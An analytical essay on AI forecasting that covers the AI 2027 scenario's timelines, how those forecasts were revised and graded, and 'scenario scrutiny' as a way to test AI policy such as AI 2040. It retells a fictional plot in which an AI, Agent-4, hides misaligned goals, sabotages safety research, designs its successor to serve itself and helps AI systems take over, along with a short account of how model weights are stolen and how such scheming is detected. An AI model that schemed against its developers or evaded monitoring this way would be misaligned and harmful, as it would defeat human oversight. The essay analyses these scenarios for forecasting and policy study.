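The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 18 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. Forecasts of AI often have this shape, because an event can be delayed by decades but can't happen before today.

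When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. The team's model estimated that a superhuman coder would arrive in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found. Some journalists later treated 2027 as a firm prediction. The team corrected this in a January 2026 post. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, they had never been confident of that year.

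In June 2025 a blogger writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. One of the main objections was to the assumption, which the team considered fairly likely, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, and the model's answer hardly depends on how capable AI is today. Titotal also objected that the curve fitted past data badly and that the team had given little justification for it. Lifland accepted some of the errors and revised the model.

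Early results seemed to support the critics. After METR tested GPT-5, a commenter under tdo's post pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* implied an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes.

In December 2025 the team replaced the model with one that linked time horizons to effective compute (the amount of training compute combined with the efficiency of the algorithms) and simulated the automation of research in more detail. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now late 2029. The team attributed most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, takeoff would come between late 2027 and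 mid-2029.

The forecast dates soon became earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward to mid-2028. By August he had moved it to November 2027, with a 10 per cent chance by January 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by April 2030. He was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave him similar dates. Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

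Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Each of them now thought it more likely than not that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows things down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Before this update, 2027 had been only the most likely year. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-level AI, which can match or beat the best human experts at virtually every mental task, will arrive before 2028.

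Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which used an internal index that merges scores from many tests. The news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来*, reported that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent. On this measure, progress had been behind *AI 2027* but was now five months ahead of it.

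They then extrapolated in several ways. A straight-line projection of research taste had the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving by the end of 2027, as did a projection of the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Extrapolating the uplift that employees report gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match the milder acceleration of May 2026 made the median later.

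Most of these methods depend on evidence from one company, which makes their agreement less convincing. METR's estimate of the speed-up also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up, AI is making progress between 1.08 and 2.5 times faster, and the low end would hardly justify a new forecast. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, though it may well be right.

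Other forecasters also changed their estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Naam's data point the other way, but the two sides are partly looking at different companies. Task data from Anthropic like OpenAI's would make it much clearer whether Anthropic's lead explains the difference.

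The dispute matters for the timing of the deal in *AI 2040*, which the United States and China sign in 2029. If the November forecasts are right, AI would probably have taken over AI research by then, so the two governments would have to reach an agreement at least a year earlier to stop before that point.

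## Writing one detailed story and checking it against events: AI 2027

Estimates of speed give a scenario writer dates, but the writer still has to work out what people would do at each one. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, does this for 2025 to 2030. It is the sequel Kokotajlo promised to his 2021 scenario, which stopped at 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year after the first scenario, and he could speculate less freely in public while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

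### Writing the story twice

The team wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it all again. They say in *AI 2027* that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

The AI 2027 team first wrote the ending they found most plausible. It was a disaster, so they wrote a second ending that starts from the same premises and turns out better. They went through several versions of it, asking what would most likely leave people in control. The second ending is a weaker claim than the first, because it shows only what the team found most plausible if people keep control.

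The AI 2027 team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which forced it to settle details that people usually leave vague. More than 100 people commented on the scenario, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Reviewers can catch a step that makes no sense, but none of them had seen a government deal with superintelligence, so their approval would show at most that the story seemed reasonable to informed people in 2025. The team also explored many branches that it didn't publish, and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

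### From automated research to a committee vote

In the story, OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research. Its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026, and by January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, makes it three times as fast. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, which might be able to escape and copy itself if it had a reason to. Outside a small group at the company, only a few dozen US officials and the Chinese spies who infiltrated OpenBrain years ago know Agent-2's full abilities.

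China's leaders begin merging the country's AI research in mid-2026, under a fictional company called DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI 2027 describes the method in detail. About 25 servers each leak 4 per cent of the file, slowly enough to avoid a big jump in network traffic, and the theft takes less than two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks that do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

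In March, OpenBrain finds a way for a model to reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. The new model, Agent-3, is more capable, but people can no longer read its reasoning. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 has also ended up with the wrong goals. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. OpenBrain devoted a small part of the training to honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it couldn't tell honest answers from those that only looked honest. Agent-4 therefore cares about succeeding at tasks and treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoying constraint. It plans to design the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

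The company finds some signs of this. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools that detect what a model is thinking about show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeovers when its work doesn't call for it. Either result could be a quirk. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would catch a real Agent-4.

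In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind.

### Two votes, two bad outcomes

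In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to its own design. Within months most senior US officials depend on Agent-5's advice. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. Both countries build robot armies under the direction of their AI systems. In 2029 they agree to a treaty, proposed by the AI systems, to replace those systems with a single successor that is supposed to serve everyone. The AI systems design the successor, and it serves them instead. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

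In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, then questions older copies separately. The copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It builds a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in English. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but researchers can read its plans, and they learn enough from its faults to train an aligned successor.

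OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and the President concentrates power to win it back. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to close five American rivals' AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Five to ten technology executives and as many government officials now control the country's best AI. They can read one another's conversations with it, so that none of them can use it to plot against the rest. Enough of them also vote to keep the 2028 election fair. But these protections depend mostly on their restraint and their fear that a colleague would talk.

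Most people in this ending become rich by today's standards, and AI cures many diseases, but even billionaires rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". In 2030 the American and Chinese AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

The slowdown doesn't end the race either. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a deal in December 2027, but neither government wants to be seen to give in or trusts the technical means of checking on the other. Some researchers later ask for more time before OpenBrain builds superintelligence, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind. The superintelligence turns out to be aligned, but the researchers couldn't have known if it weren't. People keep control partly by luck, and 10 to 20 of them end up in charge.

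The team says neither ending is a recommendation. It prefers the vote to slow down but disagrees with many other choices in both stories. It promised to publish its own proposals later, and these became *AI 2040*. The timing of the treaty is an obvious thing to change, because in both endings the United States and China reach an agreement only after their AI systems have taken over the negotiations.

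### How to grade a scenario

A general impression of a scenario's accuracy is unreliable, because a reader who expects it to be right will remember what it got right. A grader should list each claim that has a date, decide what would count as true, and score the claims one by one. The grader should score technical and political claims separately, since a writer can be good at predicting one and bad at the other. Claims that were already true when the scenario appeared deserve little credit. For example, *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain in late 2025 as having a written document of rules for its model's behaviour, which Lifland and Kokotajlo admit was an easy prediction.

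In February 2026 they graded the scenario's claims about 2025. For claims with numbers, they estimated how fast the real quantity was changing compared with the story. A pace of 65 per cent means that the real world takes ten months to cover six and a half months of the story. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

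Other forecasters made the same two mistakes about 2025. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. This comparison isn't fully independent, because the AI Futures Project also helped to write Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses the survey.

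The overall pace of 65 per cent depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores, a choice that changes the result by up to 26 percentage points. Seven of the 15 numerical claims were about compute, where growth was mostly on pace. When they counted every claim equally, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84. They thought this gave compute too much weight, because the hard part is predicting how capable AI will be with a given amount of compute. So they averaged the claims within each category first, which gave a less favourable result of 58 to 66 per cent.

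They judged most of the claims without numbers to be on pace, but not the size of the lead. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, whereas the leading American companies were actually within about two months of one another. This affects the plot because a company with a two-month lead can't slow down for long without losing it. One reader objected that nobody could check the grade because the graders hadn't named the company they thought was ahead.

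The score has since risen. In a later note, the two put the pace at about 75 per cent as of July. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. By November, they had concluded from METR's findings about Anthropic that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the story.

### Four claims about 2026

By late 2026, outsiders can check some of the next year's claims. The figures on the left come from the scenario or the timelines model behind it.

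| Forecast for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September | Anthropic had about $65 billion |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year | METR's findings imply a larger effect at Anthropic |
| By the end of the year, AI completes 80% of coding tasks that take a person three working weeks | The equivalent length is on course for about six hours |
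| China starts merging its AI research in the middle of the year | No sign of this by August |

The revenue comparison comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Anthropic had also passed the $55 billion that Lifland and Kokotajlo give as the scenario's highest figure for 2026.

The story's research speed multiplier of 1.9 applies only to algorithms, so it makes overall progress about 1.45 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues derived a figure of 1.7 for Anthropic's overall progress from METR's report, so real research is ahead of the story if METR's central estimate is right. At the low end of METR's range, it would be behind.

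Time horizons support the opposite conclusion. Three working weeks is 120 hours, and Todd's prediction of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track in October. Going from 6 to 120 hours takes 4.3 doublings, or nearly 16 months at the current rate. Companies may have better unreleased models, but those models would need an enormous lead to close that gap.

This forecast had looked excellent in February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80 per cent horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of their model. But the model's curve keeps getting steeper, so it could match the data at the start of the year and be badly wrong by the end. They had also mistakenly published a graph with a different curve, and the horizon was moving at only 0.66 times the pace of that one. The model's curve is the better test of their reasoning, though the published graph better tests what they told readers.

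If research is ahead of the story while horizons are more than a year behind, either AI can greatly speed up research without a long horizon or METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high. The team's preference for measuring coding uplift directly suggests that it leans towards the first explanation. Nobody outside Anthropic has enough of the evidence to tell which is right.

The forecast that China's government would merge the country's AI projects was the worst of the four. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they aren't China experts but would probably have heard if this had happened. Chinese companies were still announcing their own plans in November. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The scenario was closer on how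 far behind China would be. It has DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. An index that combines many tests puts the real gap at about four months, which the team suspects is an underestimate.

### The record of the 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, can be checked over a longer period. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024, counting 19 as fully right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 claims fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

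The grader also scored each claim for difficulty, from 1 for common knowledge to 5 for something that no existing trend suggested. One of the most impressive claims was Kokotajlo's estimate, made three years ahead, that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. One of the worst was that many new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024. Of seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024, only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. The technical claims seemed more accurate than the social ones, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do.

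The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. But the pattern matches what Kokotajlo told Collier about the later years. He correctly predicted that 2025 would bring AI agents that could use a computer and work for long periods. He expected companies to produce them by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

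If *AI 2027* is right about how capable AI becomes but wrong about how it is trained, that could be a serious error, although mistakes about method are usually minor in a forecast. In the scenario, Agent-4 turns against its makers because of the way they trained it. If companies reach the same level of ability with a different kind of training, their systems could have better or worse goals.

### The critics and the replies

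Critics can object that the team grades its own predictions and can change the list of claims. In August, for instance, it dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which included some of its worst misses. The team would reply that it wants to know how fast AI is moving now, and old scores are of little use for that. It also published its grades in a spreadsheet, so anyone who dislikes the selection can make their own.

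Readers also argued about public attention to AI, which the team calls its biggest error. The survey it had chosen showed no rise, but the forecasters felt that people were paying much more attention than a year earlier. A commenter replied that the forecasters spend their time among people already interested in AI, so they should trust the survey over their impressions. One of the forecasters partly agreed. He also accepted someone else's point that public attention is not evidence of how fast AI is improving, so it perhaps didn't belong in an estimate of pace. Removing it would raise the score. His second concession is a good reason to grade predictions about society separately from those about technology, but both should still be graded.

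Todd, who is not on the team, ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though he relies on the team's own figure of 70 to 90 per cent. He ranks it so highly mainly because many other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and by September it had reached 94 per cent. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar reward, in September 2026.

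It is also unclear what would have counted as failure. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of things that AI still won't be able to do, one of the scenario's writers agreed with most of the list. He said *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th percentile for aggressiveness, meaning he had thought there was about a four in five chance that AI would progress more slowly. A writer with this view can take credit if progress is fast and cite the percentile if it is slow. The team did say at publication that its medians were later than 2027. The comment was also too cautious in at least one respect. The writer agreed that by the end of 2027 AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

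The criticism of the scenario's politics is harder to answer. Its governments consist mostly of two leaders and their advisers. Rival chief executives let the President close their projects in return for a place in the merged one. Congress issues subpoenas but has no say in the committee vote that decides humanity's fate. That vote could go 6–4 either way, and AI 2027 says little about what would decide it. The team published long supplements on timelines, takeoff, security and the goals of AI systems, but nothing comparable on how governments make decisions, though its tabletop exercises come closest. The team could fairly answer that when years of progress happen in weeks, a legislature has little time to act, and a few people probably would decide.

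The story's portrayal of China is its weakest part. China appears mainly as spies, hawks and a stolen file, and it runs the same race as OpenBrain, a few months behind. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", because of constraints on the industry and the government's own priorities. Chinese AI companies seem to jacquesthibs to take human-level AI seriously now, but not yet to think in terms of superintelligence. A government that isn't trying to build superintelligence might be easier to make a deal with, or might see less need for a deal.

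Diplomacy has also begun earlier than in the story, where China's approaches to the US in August 2027 lead nowhere. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The same week, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But China's official record of the meeting gives little detail, and the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down.

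The spy plot reflects a serious security concern. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security in mid-2026 is good enough to stop major criminal groups. Lifland and colleagues doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, since neither is yet secure against current AI agents. They also expect that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the weights.

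### What a good start says about 2027

The team was always less confident about the later part of the story. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extrapolate straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI speeds up its own development from 2027, and the team thought the real pace could be up to five times slower or faster than the one it described. Once the story reaches October 2027, the team is guessing the strategy of systems more capable than people, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

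Early accuracy can make some of these later claims much more credible, though it doesn't settle them. As an illustration, suppose a reader gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that AI will soon take over its own development, and thinks the record of the past two years is three times as likely if this view is right as if it is wrong. The record should then raise the reader's estimate to about 43 per cent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8)).

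The same record is almost irrelevant to other claims. Revenue and test scores would have looked much the same whether or not a future Agent-4 would secretly work against its makers, so they are almost no evidence either way. They also don't help predict how a committee would vote. Kokotajlo has been right so often that someone might still trust his judgement more in general, but both of his scenarios have done better on technology than on society, and the two endings depend heavily on what governments do.

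When Collier asked how much his record should persuade her, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* should be easier to get right than his 2021 scenario because it extends fewer years ahead, but harder because it predicts more changes in technology, including large organisations of AI agents and completely new designs.

Some of the scenario's untested predictions can soon be checked. The weights are stolen in February 2027, and an AI that codes better and more cheaply than the best human programmers arrives in March. The most important prediction may be that the leading models will stop reasoning in English by about April. If the first systems to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, the team says, researchers will find it much easier to notice wrong goals, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A committee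 like the one in the scenario would then have better evidence than a few ambiguous test results, though its members would still hold the same power.

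## Testing a policy by writing out how it would unfold

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz says one strong criticism of *AI 2027* is its lack of advice. The AI Futures Project responded with a second scenario rather than an ordinary policy paper, because it thinks most proposals for handling advanced AI turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny".

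A forecaster writing a scenario asks at each point what would most likely happen next. Someone testing a policy asks the same question but assumes that one actor, usually the government receiving the advice, will carry out the policy, while everyone else behaves as they probably would. The Government Office for Science instead leaves UK policy out of its scenarios so that a department can test any policy against several futures. Scenario scrutiny starts from one policy and looks for ways it could go wrong.

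### From a slogan to a sequence of events

The advice in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* amounts to a procedure:

1. State the policy precisely enough that someone could carry it out. "Democratic, multinational development" of AI sounds good, but the writer has to say which countries take part and what they vote on.
2. Write down who does what, and when.
3. After each step, let everyone affected respond in their own interest, including those who want the policy to fail.
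4. Look for any step that depends on luck or contradicts another part of the story.
5. Change the policy and write the story again.

Letting opponents respond is probably the hardest part. The project checks this by asking whether the scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. A writer whose scenario has two rivals sign a treaty can easily forget that both were racing until then and are probably looking for a way out. Tabletop exercises help because each player pursues the interests of one role and nobody is trying to preserve a planned plot.

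Leaders don't always follow their interests. A commenter on the post gave President Trump's tariffs as an example and thought the equilibrium test was useless for such a government. The AI Futures Project replied that the test is only a sanity check. It counts against a plan if a major actor has to act against its own incentives, but the writer can still defend the plan by explaining why that actor will probably do so.

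The team's best evidence that the procedure works comes from its own drafting. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then it noticed that a robust agreement would need verification, and that much of the technology for it didn't exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it, named after the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. Arms-control negotiators already knew that treaties need verification, but writing the story showed the team when the technology would have to be ready, and the team says this changed what it wants governments to do now.

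Writing down who does what also makes it harder to hide who holds power. Another commenter pointed out that every scenario contains assumptions, often unstated, about who may decide and who can overrule them. Someone can call for a pause in AI development without saying who gives the order, but a scenario writer has to name that person, and readers can then ask what else that person could order.

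### Beating China and suing developers

Many AI strategies assume that the United States should beat China to AGI. To test this idea, suppose an American company has AGI and an alarmed Chinese government is a year away from its own. The writer Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what America would do with that year and its millions of AI workers. It could use the workers to hack Chinese AI projects, or it could bomb the data centres or sell China a licence. It could also do nothing in particular and enjoy very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive.

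"Beat China" doesn't specify which of these options to take, and their outcomes could be very different. Sabotage could start a war, while a year of growth might leave America facing an equally capable rival. A supporter can fix the proposal by picking one option, but must then defend it and say who in America gives the millions of AI workers their orders.

Liability law looks more practical, since a developer that has to pay for the harm its AI causes should take more care. The project places such a law in the world of *AI 2027*, at the moment when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with DeepCent close behind. A liability law passed in 2026 might have prevented some careless product releases by then, but it would hardly affect this decision, because nobody could sue OpenBrain after an AI takeover.

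A defender of liability could reply that the main danger is people misusing AI, in which case the courts will still exist afterwards, or that liability solves only one part of the problem and belongs in a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. It thinks the test works best on grand plans. For modest ones, it suggests finding a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how much the most likely story had to be changed to produce it.

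The liability example shows that the policy does little about one particular danger, and someone who thinks *AI 2027* is implausible has no reason to drop the policy. Passing the test doesn't prove much either. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client wouldn't award the contract because of the blueprint alone, but would be foolish not to ask for one.

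### What *AI 2040* recommends and what it predicts

*AI 2040* recommends adopting Plan A and predicts what would follow. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good choices in the scenario because the writers have decided that it will, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. China's acceptance of the deal is therefore a prediction that the writers have to justify. One reason is that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

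This division makes the scenario easier to argue with, but harder to check against events. Readers can check the predictions in *AI 2027* as their dates pass, but they can check most of those in *AI 2040* only if governments adopt something like the plan.

The division also assumes that many political obstacles have been overcome. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a stress test can't just assume the political transformation on which the policy depends. An American president who wanted Plan A would need Congress to pass laws and provide money, and would need the Senate's consent for a formal treaty. The private companies that own the laboratories and data centres could also go to court.

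The assumption is reasonable if the question is whether the plan would work once adopted. There is little point in campaigning for a plan that would fail even then. But after America adopts Plan A, later presidents, Congress and the courts have to keep making good choices for about ten years, so the assumption affects the whole story, not only its opening.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would realistically come first and make the deal more likely. That month the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, according to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). This is the last step of the procedure, revising the policy, although the team did it after publishing the scenario.

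### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts of *AI 2040*, made the best-known objection to its form in an essay called "Selective Optimism". He describes the scenario as an optimistic forecast and objects that readers can't tell whether the writers included an event because they want it to happen or because they thought it realistic.

The date in the title is a good example. In the story, people hand over a large part of their control to AI systems in 2040, and superintelligence soon follows. Mowshowitz reports that Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and that the writers would too. Alexander, speaking for himself, says the intelligence explosion follows the handover so closely only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them until 2100. The 2040 timing is therefore neither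 advice nor, on his account, much of a prediction.

Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, replied by pointing to "Plan A Assumptions", a supplement the team wrote partly to separate the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The team admits in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it wishes it had done better, and calls the blurring of the two an inherent difficulty of the format.

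Larsen's reply should satisfy a policy analyst who has time to read the supplement. It does little for other readers, and Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss Plan A won't have read even the main text. Ngo suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a story like this needs dates and critics would have mocked their absence. Labeling each major event as something the writers recommend, expect or needed for the plot might have helped more than either the supplement or removing the dates.

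Other readers complain that the story needs too much luck. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first felt that "too many low probability things have to go right" and took this to mean the plan was unrealistic. He then concluded instead that the problem is very hard and that this is the best plan anyone has for it.

Hobbhahn's answer is sound, because a plan with a small chance of success is still worth choosing if every alternative has a smaller one. The plan's supporters would also be working to bring about some of the unlikely steps, so a critic should take that effort into account when judging how likely they are. But the plan still has the weakness of relying on a long chain of events, and how much that matters depends on what happens when a step fails. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors, thinks that a partial or badly executed version of Plan A would still achieve much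 of the benefit. Tyler John, who had the same first reaction as Hobbhahn, still wants more nimble plans.

### The same form, a different conclusion

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks it is "not very hard to design a scenario that implicitly favours a particular outcome". In his view, the details then make the story seem more coherent than it is. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that writing a coherent scenario is very difficult. Its writers often found that an idea they liked was inconsistent with another part of the story, and had to choose between them.

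They are probably right that consistency rules out many plots, but it leaves many others, and writers with different aims can choose among them. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) is an example. Its writers name *AI 2027* as a major inspiration, thank Kokotajlo and Larsen, and share their belief that AI will change the world within years. They say their story isn't a prediction and is meant to shake Europe into action. The scenario came out on 11 June 2026 and runs to 18,000 words, according to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

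In the story, Germany and France propose in 2027 that critical public services should use only European AI. An open model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos then sets off a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's systems and demand payment. The victims are the organisations that had already switched to weaker European systems. In 2029 the United States rations its best AI by country and halves the computing capacity that most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. By 2031 Washington is about to seize ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines essential for producing chips. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China, or decline alone.

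*Europe 2031* recommends a huge programme of data centres, built in partnership with American companies, and changes to labour law that let firms adopt AI faster while the state supports displaced workers. *AI 2040* recommends slowing down. Their recommendations don't entirely conflict, since *Europe 2031* also warns of loss of control and extreme concentration of power, and raises the hope that a stronger Europe could mediate between the United States and China. Still, an official who read only one scenario would come away with very different priorities from someone who read only the other.

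The ransomware attack shows how a plot can favour a policy, because it harms precisely the organisations that followed the advice the writers oppose. A writer who favoured European AI could have had an American company cut off its European customers first, which is also plausible, and those same organisations would have been the ones still working.

In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike makes the more serious criticism that the story vividly shows the harm of doing nothing if its premises are true, but not the harm of acting on them if they are false. The story's target is for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031. She calculates that, on the story's growth assumptions, this would mean expanding data-centre capacity from about 2 gigawatts to 55. Running continuously, those data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's electricity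 consumption in 2024. Europe would also depend more heavily on three American cloud companies.

By the AI Futures Project's standard, *Europe 2031* tests the wrong policy. It works out what happens if Europe carries on as it is, then adds recommendations without writing the story in which Europe follows them. Frederike in effect starts that story. If Europe builds the data centres and Washington promises access to the best models in return, would Washington keep its promise when computing capacity runs short in 2029? In the existing plot, Washington rations its allies' access as soon as supplies are tight, so the new story would need to explain why a guarantee would hold. Data centres on European soil might give Europe something to bargain with, but American companies would still control the models.

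Hwang's *Brussels 2031* parodies the scenario format. It describes the continent that "got it right", where every risk has been mitigated, and keeps a running count of the cookie banners that Europeans have clicked.

### Signs of a careful test

Scenarios are still useful despite Krier's objection, but readers need ways to tell whether a scenario tests a policy or just promotes it. One way is to check whether the writers state their policy's downsides. The AI Futures Project admits that it doesn't love its own proposal for taxing AI persuasion. In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a team member also grants that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are today, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to handle it badly. That concession is important because Plan A is meant to prevent concentration of power, but few officials will see it in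 a comment thread.

Readers should also look for branches in which the policy fails. *AI 2040* considers what happens if China cheats aggressively, or if regulators wrongly accept the evidence that an AI system is safe. According to Friedman, it also estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Someone who read only the main story, where the agreement survives, would probably guess a much lower figure.

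*AI 2040* does worst at giving rival plans equal care. It includes short scenarios for the alternatives, but one of the writers admitted under the AI Futures Project's launch post that he had made them less detailed and left them without a definite outcome. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) asked others to write competing scenarios, including an indefinite halt, limits on countries' stocks of chips, and a single international project. He also asked for versions of Plan A that change one major assumption, and stories about plans he considers worse but easier to carry out.

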